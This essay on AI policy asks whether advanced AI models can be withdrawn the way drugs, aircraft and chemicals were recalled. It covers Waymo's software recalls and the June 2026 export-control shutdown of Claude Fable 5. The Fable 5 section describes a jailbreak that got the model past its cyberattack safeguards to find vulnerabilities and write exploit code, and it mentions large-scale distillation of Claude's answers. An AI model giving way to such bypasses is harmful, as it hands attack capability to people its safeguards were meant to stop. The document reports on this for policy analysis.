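# Why withdrawing advanced AI may differ from recalling drugs, aircraft and chemicals

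## What made past withdrawals of drugs, aircraft and chemicals possible

Withdrawing a product means ending its supply or use because of a danger. A manufacturer may recall what it has sold, a regulator may ground a fleet of aircraft, an operator may shut a system down, and governments may agree to phase out a chemical over a decade or more. Societies have done all of these many times, and people who want a way to remove dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) often point to that record. In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes him alongside several writers who use the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulation of medicines as a model.

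Some withdrawals remove one product and some remove a whole class. When Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, Celebrex, a chemically similar drug, stayed on sale. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 left thousands of older 737s flying. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, removed a family of chemicals no matter who made them. In AI, a single-model withdrawal takes one model out of use while comparable models stay available. A class withdrawal takes out every model of a given kind or above a given level of capability. People who argue about whether AI "can be recalled" often mean different kinds of withdrawal, and evidence about how easily one model can be removed does not apply to removing all comparable models.

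### Five precedents

Merck announced the worldwide withdrawal of Vioxx (rofecoxib) on 30 September 2004, after a three-year trial showed that long-term users had about twice the heart attack risk of patients on a placebo. About 20 million Americans had taken the drug (Los Angeles Times, 2004), and its worldwide sales in the previous year were $2.5 billion (PBS, 2004). The FDA wrote that day that Merck had made the decision "independent of input from FDA" (*Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers*, 2004). David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 excess cases of heart attack and sudden cardiac death in the United States (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). His superior disputed the figure at the same hearing.

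A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157. Flight-control software called MCAS played a key role in both crashes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model three days after the second crash, hours after Canada had joined about 40 other countries in barring it (Miller and Gillies, 2019). The FAA lifted the grounding after 20 months, in November 2020, and required design changes before any of the aircraft could carry passengers again (FAA, 2021).

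Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants from the 1930s onward and later as spray-can propellants. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. It initially required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. After amendments, it required them to end nearly all production by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010.

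Asbestos, a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral, causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, often decades after workers breathe it in. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a phase-out of most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court threw out most of the rule in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. The EPA did not ban chrysotile, the last form of asbestos still used in the country, until March 2024, and it gave some industrial users up to twelve years to stop.

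Takata, a Japanese car-parts supplier, filled its airbag inflators with ammonium nitrate. Heat and humidity can degrade this chemical until the inflator bursts and throws metal into the car. Ruptures have killed more than two dozen people in the United States, where the recalls grew to about 67 million inflators. Manufacturers could not produce that many replacements at once, so in 2015 the federal car-safety regulator took over the schedule and put older cars in hot, humid regions first. Some owners received a new inflator of the same basic design as a temporary fix, and dealers later had to replace that one too.

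### Seven conditions

Seven circumstances made the successful withdrawals possible, and most of the problems in the others arose because one or more of them was missing. The list is an interpretation of a handful of cases and is not based on a theory, but it is specific enough to test against AI.

Withdrawing a product requires attributable harm, meaning damage that people can detect and trace to the product. The 737 MAX met this condition quickly. Two nearly new aircraft of that model crashed within five months, and the wreckage and satellite tracking of the second showed similarities to the first. Vioxx did not meet it for years. Heart attacks are common among people old enough to have arthritis, so doctors could not tell from a single patient whether the drug was to blame, and the excess appeared only when researchers compared large groups. Graham told the senators that by November 2000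 a Merck trial had found a fivefold increase with high doses, compared with the older painkiller naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. Graham's own study, with the health insurer Kaiser Permanente, took nearly three more years. He asked the senators to imagine the same toll as 500 to 900 airliners crashing over five years, a loss that people would have noticed without epidemiological research.

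A withdrawal also requires someone with the legal power to order it and a standard of evidence for using that power. The FAA is in a strong position on both, because US law lets its Administrator issue orders that take effect immediately when he determines that an air safety emergency exists. Its order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited similarities between the crashes that "warrant further investigation of the possibility of a shared cause", without claiming to know why the aircraft had crashed. Airlines that disobeyed risked their operating certificates. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to petition a court, but the aircraft were already grounded. The FAA had also used this power against the Boeing 787 in 2013 over its lithium-ion batteries, according to The Regulatory Review's *The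 Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). By contrast, the EPA had a statute and a large body of medical evidence behind its 1989 asbestos rule, but the court read the statute as requiring more than the agency had shown.

The FDA has limited power to force a drug off the market. It "does not have authority to mandate a recall of a human drug", the agency wrote in its *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* (2010). It can ask a company to recall a drug and, if the company refuses, go to court for a seizure or an injunction. Companies usually recall a defective drug to avoid that. Congress gave the agency a mandatory recall power during the opioid crisis, but only for controlled substances, according to Pink Sheet's *The Quality Lowdown*. The FDA can also withdraw its approval of a drug, but it must first notify the maker and offer a hearing, under the federal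 rule in the eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*. If a drug poses an "imminent hazard to the public health", the health secretary may suspend approval first and hold the hearing afterwards. The secretary did this in 1977 to phenformin, a diabetes drug, and had to defend the decision in federal court, whose *Memorandum and Order* quotes the statute. The AI Now Institute concludes that the FDA has most leverage before a drug reaches the market, when the company needs its approval to sell the drug, and that both its powers and its record are weaker after that.

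A withdrawal goes faster when there is a chokepoint, a place or company through which supply or use must pass. A small group of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so a treaty binding their governments covered nearly all of the supply. Merck was the only maker of Vioxx, so it could tell pharmacists in one letter that the withdrawal was "effective immediately" (Merck, 2004). Asbestos had no chokepoint, because mines on several continents supplied makers of roofing, brake linings, pipes, insulation and many other goods.

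Withdrawal also depends on a traceable stock, meaning that the units already in use can be found and taken back, or that they wear out or get used up. In its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), the FAA counted 387 MAX aircraft worldwide, 74 of them on the US register, and named all 59 operators. The last MAX carrying passengers landed in Newark on the evening of the grounding order, according to Fortune (2019). Vioxx tablets were harder to locate, but patients could return them for a refund, and any that remained would soon be swallowed or expire. Asbestos also fails this condition, because it stays in walls and ceilings long after a ban on selling it.

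An independent substitute does the same job without sharing the defect. Patients who stopped taking Vioxx could switch to naproxen, which was harder on the stomach but was linked to far fewer heart attacks in Merck's own trial. Celebrex was a less certain substitute because it belonged to the same chemical family, and in 2005 the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw a third member of that family, Bextra. The stopgap Takata inflators shared the defect and delayed the danger only because new propellant takes years to degrade. Even a good substitute does not guarantee action. Graham described the case of Rezulin, a diabetes drug that caused liver failure. It left the British market in December 1997 but stayed on the American market until March 2000, although American doctors could prescribe many safer diabetes drugs throughout.

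Even when a substitute is on the way, users must be able to tolerate the loss of function until it arrives. Airlines could do so when the 737 MAX was grounded. United Airlines expected the grounding to affect 40 of its 4,800 daily flights, Fortune reported, and the model made up about 3 percent of the US mainline fleet, according to BloombergQuint's *Boeing's Grounded 737 Max*. Southwest, the largest American operator of the MAX, cancelled about 130 flights a day, and airlines used other aircraft or leased replacements. The figures were this low in large part because Boeing had far more MAX jets on order than in service. Owners of cars with Takata airbags had no such spare capacity. Cars with suspect inflators could still get them to work, and many owners kept driving while they waited for replacement inflators.

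The last condition is that the product is passive, meaning it takes no part in the decision about its own removal. All five precedents met this condition, and no past withdrawal offers a case where it failed, so nobody designing a recall has had reason to write it down. The closest parallel is resistance from people with a stake in the product. Graham testified that FDA managers pressed him to change his conclusions about Vioxx, and asbestos companies were among those who brought the lawsuit that undid the 1989 rule. In both cases, people had to defend the product. Product-safety law has not previously dealt with a product that can itself talk with its users or with the officials weighing its removal.

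### When removal is worth its cost

The seven conditions concern whether a withdrawal can work. Whether anyone ought to attempt it is a different matter, and a simple rule captures most of the reasoning: withdraw when

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the danger is real, H is the size of the harm if it is, and C is the cost of removal after substitutes are counted. All of this has to be in a common unit, which is already a contestable step when one side of the scale holds deaths and the other holds pain or cancelled flights.

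Suppose regulators think there is a 20 percent chance that a painkiller causes 5,000 deaths a year. The expected harm, p × H, is 0.2 × 5,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that, with no other painkiller available, removing it would cause suffering as bad as 1,500 deaths a year. This harm from removal, C, exceeds p × H, so the drug should stay. If other painkillers could replace nine-tenths of its benefit, C would fall to 150 and the drug should be withdrawn, even though the evidence against it had not changed.

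Dividing both sides by H shows that removal is worthwhile when the probability of danger, p, exceeds C/H. In the second version of the example, that threshold is 150/5,000, or 3 percent. Graham's complaint about his own agency, the FDA, was essentially that its threshold was too high. He said it treated a drug as safe until someone could show with 95 percent certainty that it was not, and he compared this to leaving the umbrella at home unless the forecast gave at least a 95 percent chance of rain. (Strictly, a statistical test at the 95 percent level limits how often a safe drug would look dangerous by chance, not the probability that a particular drug is dangerous, but his complaint still holds.) Under the rule, requiring 95 percent certainty makes sense only when the losses from removal would be nearly as large as the harm from the danger itself. The FAA's standard in March 2019, a possible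 shared cause that deserved investigation, is much closer to what the rule recommends for a product with easy substitutes.

The FAA had not always applied that standard. In December 2018, between the two crashes, its staff estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The staff expected the fleet to reach 4,800 aircraft. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which it expected by July 2019.

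A rough calculation may help explain why letting the aircraft keep flying did not look reckless at the time. Spread evenly, 15 crashes over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years come to about one per 10,000 aircraft-years. At that rate, 387 aircraft flying for seven months would have roughly a 2 percent chance of another crash. The second crash came three months after the estimate. That could have been bad luck, but more likely the estimated risk was too low. The staff had assumed that 99 in 100 pilots would respond correctly if MCAS misfired, but in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, long enough to lose a real aircraft. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared that result with the FAA.

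The rule depends on accurate estimates, and the seller of the product often has the best information about p. When H is enormous and p is small and disputed, p times H can be above or below C depending on whose guess is used, and there may be no record of past accidents to settle the dispute. The decision is easier because a withdrawal need not be permanent. Grounding the MAX allowed time to find the fault, and a pause generally costs less than a ban.

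### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem common to all of these cases in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In the terms of the rule, C is low while p and H are unknown, but has risen by the time they are known. The MAX's fault happened to be discovered early, with 387 aircraft in service. If 4,800 had been in service, the FAA would have faced a much worse choice.

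Medicines generally need approval before sale, so a company must produce evidence of a drug's harms and benefits before any patients depend on it. Approval doesn't catch every problem. The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999, and the drug was later withdrawn. The AI Now Institute thinks general-purpose AI models would be harder to review this way, because nobody can list in advance all the uses an evaluator would need to test. It thinks FDA-style review is better suited to particular applications, such as a tool for one medical task.

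### Two opening positions on AI

How hard an AI model is to withdraw depends first on where its weights are. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that the developer adjusts repeatedly during training and that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users send it text and receive answers over the internet without ever holding a copy. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines without the developer's knowledge.

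The business writer Faisal Hoque put the case that the comparison with medicines fails in March 2026, in Fast Company's *You can't recall AI like a defective drug*. He rests it on three differences:

- Barriers to entry. A new drug costs $1.1 billion on average to bring to market, so regulators face a limited number of identifiable companies. Hoque thinks that people can build capable AI models for a fraction of that and adapt them on consumer hardware, which would leave a regulator with potentially anyone, anywhere, to watch.
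- Physical form. Drugs need raw materials, factories and distribution, and an inspector can stand at each of those points. Model weights can cross a border in perfect copies at almost no cost. "Once it is in the wild," he writes, "it stays in the wild."
- Speed. Drug approval assumes years of testing, while AI companies release new models within weeks or months of each other, so a model might be obsolete before a review of it had ended.

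In terms of the seven conditions, Hoque denies that AI has a chokepoint or a traceable stock, and he doubts that any authority could gather its evidence in time. His argument about copying is strongest for open-weight models. He extends it to hosted models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had just disclosed that three Chinese laboratories used 24,000 accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges out of Claude. Switching off a hosted model does not disable other models already trained on its answers. Hoque's claim about barriers to entry is weaker, at least for the most capable systems, because adapting an existing model on a laptop is very different from training a leading one.

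The opposing position is that a hosted AI model is easier to withdraw than any drug. Merck had to reach pharmacists and patients in some 80 countries and pay for the returned tablets, and the grounding of the MAX depended on 59 operators and several dozen governments. The provider of a hosted model has nothing to collect because it controls the only authorised copies. It can stop answering requests from every user at once, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 under a government order. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) discusses a related case, AI companion bots, which are chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. It argues that the laws their critics call bans would work better as recalls, like those that carmakers and drug companies already face.

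Hoque is concerned about dangers such as engineered pathogens, which could come from any sufficiently capable model, so addressing his concern would require withdrawing the whole class of such models. A provider that switches off a model on its own servers withdraws only that model. Whether providers could together withdraw the whole class depends on how many providers there are, who can give them orders, and how many copies of comparable models are already on other people's machines.

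## AI in medical devices and cars: recalls that already happen

Manufacturers already recall products that contain AI, under the same laws that cover any other scanner or car. The AI in these products usually does one job, and a regulator has a record of the product. Often the manufacturer can fix the fault without taking the product back.

US rules count a software fix as a recall. The FDA's definition of a medical device recall covers both removing the device and correcting it where it is, by repair, relabelling or a software change. Federal law requires a carmaker that finds a safety defect to remedy it free of charge, and the remedy can be an update sent over the mobile network. When the remedy is a software update, only the faulty version goes out of use. Anthropic's safeguard update that ended the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 was a correction of this kind.

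### Medical devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for 950 AI-enabled devices that the agency had cleared (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3 percent. Those 60 devices accounted for 182 recall events, because the researchers counted each recall number separately for each device it covered.

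Manufacturers attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost function. Most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards, so the total is not a count of AI failures. A scanner recalled for a loose part would count the same as one recalled because its algorithm misread an image.

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4 percent) occurred within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate that earlier research had reported for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Nearly all AI devices take this route. The manufacturer must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but does not have to test it on patients first.

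Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall of devices with reported validation (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of devices from other companies (2.4 to 14.6). Both figures are adjusted for year of clearance and medical specialty.

The first result fits the idea that skipping clinical tests lets faults reach the market. The second is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too soon, and they call for more research. But public companies made 98.7 percent of the recalled units. The analysis also did not adjust for how widely hospitals used each device, and a device used in more hospitals has more chances to fail and be reported.

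Correcting a device in place can still take a long time. When the study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls remained open, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. The count leaves out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so the number of corrections is probably higher.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reached its products much more easily. It gave the dates in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator.

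The fault arose from an interaction between new software and an existing feature meant to keep Waymo's cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The new software, in a release dated 20 August 2025 that Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the system could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car would drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

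On 22 September a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went past it. Waymo's monitoring detected this, but the company only later identified it as the first known case of the fault. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), cites a single media report, about a car in Atlanta that had driven around a bus near children getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had very likely been other incidents.

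In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events, found the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided to release it ahead of the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct a recall, and the company filed the form eight days later.

The work was already finished when the recall became official. Waymo owned every car, so it had no other owners or dealers to notify. The last update came eight weeks after the first known event, whereas the Takata recalls ran for years because millions of owners had to bring their cars in.

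Waymo kept the cars on the road throughout. It knew of 12 traffic citations for the fault but no collisions. The Austin school district asked it to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Stopping for a few hours a day would have cost the company little compared with the possible harm to a child. Waymo said its cars behaved better around school buses than human drivers do. If so, and if people would have made the same trips in ordinary cars, a pause could have made the streets slightly more dangerous. The district had no way to check Waymo's claim for the streets around its own schools.

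### Whether the fix worked

Tesla's Autopilot recall shows that a company can finish an update without settling whether the product is safe. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the cars an over-the-air update that added more warnings and checks. About four months later, after further crashes involving updated cars, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the update was enough.

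The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, days after it understood Waymo to have updated its cars, although some of the cars involved may not have received the update yet. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January 2026 the district had counted 23 violations and said they had continued after the recall.

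The update may not have addressed the cause of one of the later incidents. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for an Austin school bus and sent a question to a human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not order recalls. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which lends some support to Waymo's point about human drivers.

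In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the fix had been adequate, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The agency said that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. But the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix was almost a year, so most of the incidents could fall in the second period even if the rate had dropped sharply. To calculate a rate, NHTSA would need to know how often the cars met stopped school buses, and it had asked Waymo for this information in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. The update did not end the violations, and there is not enough public evidence to tell how much it reduced them.

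Waymo's record on freeways is worse. In April and May 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. Waymo told the regulator that it restricted freeway driving, updated the software on 3,871 vehicles and resumed freeway service on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from all California freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide. It also filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes and was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual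 traffic control*.

Before the November incidents, Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the company's repeated failures cast doubt on how it tests such updates. He asked whether a shift towards end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained system handles most of the driving, had made faults harder to fix. The question is still open, but it matters for any AI recall. Someone replacing an airbag inflator can inspect the new part, but a developer can test a trained system in many situations and still miss the one in which the fault comes back.

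The freeway order also shows that a regulator can stop one use of a product without withdrawing the whole product. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on California's surface streets. This was possible because Waymo can turn off freeway driving separately and the state can check that it has done so.

### How people notice the harm

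A recall starts when someone connects an incident to a product. In medicine, much of this happens through adverse-event reports, accounts of injuries, malfunctions and near misses sent to a central body. Device manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events to the FDA, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily. Each report concerns an identifiable device with a known maker.

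Self-driving companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, but passing a school bus without hitting anyone is not a crash. When NHTSA opened its Waymo investigation, it had one media story and no complaints from the public or reports from the manufacturer. Most of the evidence from Austin came from cameras that the school district had mounted on its buses to catch drivers who passed them illegally. The footage was useful because the law is clear about when a driver must stop, and because the car belonged to a company that could be asked about it. NHTSA asked Waymo for the identification number of every vehicle, the software version running at each incident, and video. Failing to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

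*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar reporting system for general-purpose AI models. The system would start with a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, because a broad list could overwhelm the agency with minor complaints. The main developers would have to report these events, while businesses that build on the models and ordinary users could report voluntarily. To encourage honest reporting, the system could protect companies from punishment if they reported promptly and had not been wilfully negligent. Where a regulator already collects reports, as the FDA does for medical devices, it would also receive the AI incident reports and other agencies would have access to them.

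This would help, but tracing harm to a general-purpose model would still be much harder than tracing it to a Waymo car. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies a patient's claim using software built on such a model. The patient gets a letter from the insurer and may not know that a model was involved, let alone which one. The fault could lie in the model, the software company's changes to it, the insurer's instructions or the employee who approved the letter. Gailmard and colleagues note that companies adapting a model can weaken its safety features or introduce new risks, and that there are too many such companies to regulate easily. The same model might also be giving bad legal advice elsewhere, and a complaint about that would go to a different agency or to none.

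Reports are also hard to interpret without knowing how often people use a model for a given purpose. Fifty reports of dangerous advice about drug doses would be alarming if the model had answered 10,000 such questions, but much less so if it had answered 100 million. Gailmard and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. NHTSA had the same difficulty with school buses, but it could ask a single company for the missing figure. With a general-purpose model, someone would first have to decide which of its many uses to count.

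A language model offered for a single purpose can be easier to judge. In November 2022 Meta launched Galactica, a model to help scientists find and write up research. Users quickly got it to produce fake papers and an encyclopedia-style article about bears in space, and Meta took the public demonstration down after three days, without an order from a regulator. Because Meta had advertised Galactica as a scientific tool, anyone who knew the science could see that it didn't work as advertised.

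### Why one function matters more than AI

Most of the seven conditions hold for these products. Regulators have authority over them, and the manufacturer is a chokepoint because it controls the software. The stock is traceable, down to the software version on each of Waymo's cars. Substitutes exist, since a doctor can usually read a scan without the AI and a passenger can take a taxi with a human driver. For most users the gap in service is tolerable, as it was when Waymo stopped using freeways. The products are also passive, since a robotaxi does not try to persuade its passengers or the DMV that a restriction is wrong. Attributable harm is the weakest condition, because people had to notice the school-bus violations through channels other than the official reporting system, but it held once they had.

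How easily a product can be recalled depends very little on whether it contains AI. Waymo's driving system uses sophisticated machine learning, yet its recall was in some ways simpler than that of Takata's airbags, which contained no AI. It mattered far more that Waymo's system only drives cars. NHTSA therefore had a clear claim to jurisdiction and a traffic law to measure the cars against, and stopping all or part of the product would deprive people only of rides.

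A general-purpose model can be built into a medical device. If a hospital device used one to draft radiology reports and the reports were wrong, the manufacturer could recall the device, and the FDA would know which company to contact. The recall would cover only that device, so the model would remain available to its other users, including people asking about their own scans.

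## A hosted model switched off by government order: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic AI model already in public use, and by that night nobody anywhere could use it. Hindustan Times' *In a first, Anthropic pulls two key AI models* described this as the first known case of a leading AI company taking a public model offline on the US government's instructions.

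Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are versions of one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding unknown software flaws and combining them into working attacks. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to vetted organisations that would use it for defence, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

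### From release to return

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak (a way past Fable 5's safeguards) and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market.

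Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent a letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded the shutdown with a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. Fable 5 replied at 9:57 p.m., but at 9:59 p.m., 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, the script received an error message.

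Restoring the models took much longer. Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved Mythos 5 users, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed off. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could choose who had access to it.

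### Why everyone lost access

Lutnick had required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported. He had not ordered a shutdown, and the licence requirement did not stop Americans from using Fable 5.

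The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not their citizenship. If Anthropic had blocked only connections from abroad, it would still have broken the order by serving foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a French engineer living in Texas. It therefore switched both models off for everyone.

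### Export law and a model that stays on its server

The government used export law as a substitute for a power it did not have. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of new models but, as The Irish Times noted, did not let the government block a release.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the likely legal basis for the order. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technical information as well as physical goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The bureau can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public comment period that a new regulation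 would need. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds this framework plausible on its face, but it is hard to say what Anthropic exports when someone in Paris types a question and gets an answer. Before the letter became public, he considered three possibilities.

The weights are the best fit because they are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights never leave the provider's servers, so a control on them would affect Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, rather than ordinary users. Some of those employees might be needed to fix the jailbreak.

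A second possible export is the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and controlled items include tools for cyberattacks. An answer that helped someone build such a tool might be an export. That could justify blocking those answers, but it is a weak reason to block unrelated requests, such as one for a recipe.

The last possibility is that any use of the model from abroad is an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners using American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend the controls to such use, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

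In his letter, Lutnick put the licence requirement on the two models themselves and did not identify any particular outputs, according to an essay for the Harvard Law Review. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", and that it might also conflict with court decisions protecting published computer code as speech. Loveless (2026) gives the government's side in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and if officials thought a jailbreak might give foreigners cyberattack capabilities, the cautious course was to stop the export first and argue about the technical merits afterwards.

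The FAA also acted first when it grounded the 737 MAX, but it published its reason, whereas Lutnick gave Anthropic none. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). The Commerce Department could therefore have a model shut off within hours, but it had no public standard for when to do so. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should write one. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

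### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case in a post on X on 13 June. His account is partly second-hand, because he based it on conversations with people inside and outside government. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said that the government then acted "reluctantly", and that the order was unrelated to its earlier disputes with Anthropic, which was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to stop using its models. He thought that a bypass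 that let people operate a cyberweapon had to be serious.

Tom's Hardware also cites a Semafor report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected to "recalling" a product used by hundreds of millions of people over this, and said the same standard would stop every company from releasing new models.

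In both accounts, the government asked for a fix or a withdrawal and Anthropic kept the model online. The accounts differ on whether the request was reasonable. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that it came without warning. Anthropic could have withdrawn the model voluntarily but chose not to. A proper fix within 90 minutes was probably never possible, since Anthropic needed up to two and a half weeks to train a filter against the bypass and get the controls lifted.

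Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) describes a test of the company's claim that the jailbreak exposed nothing special. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that its own less capable Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code.

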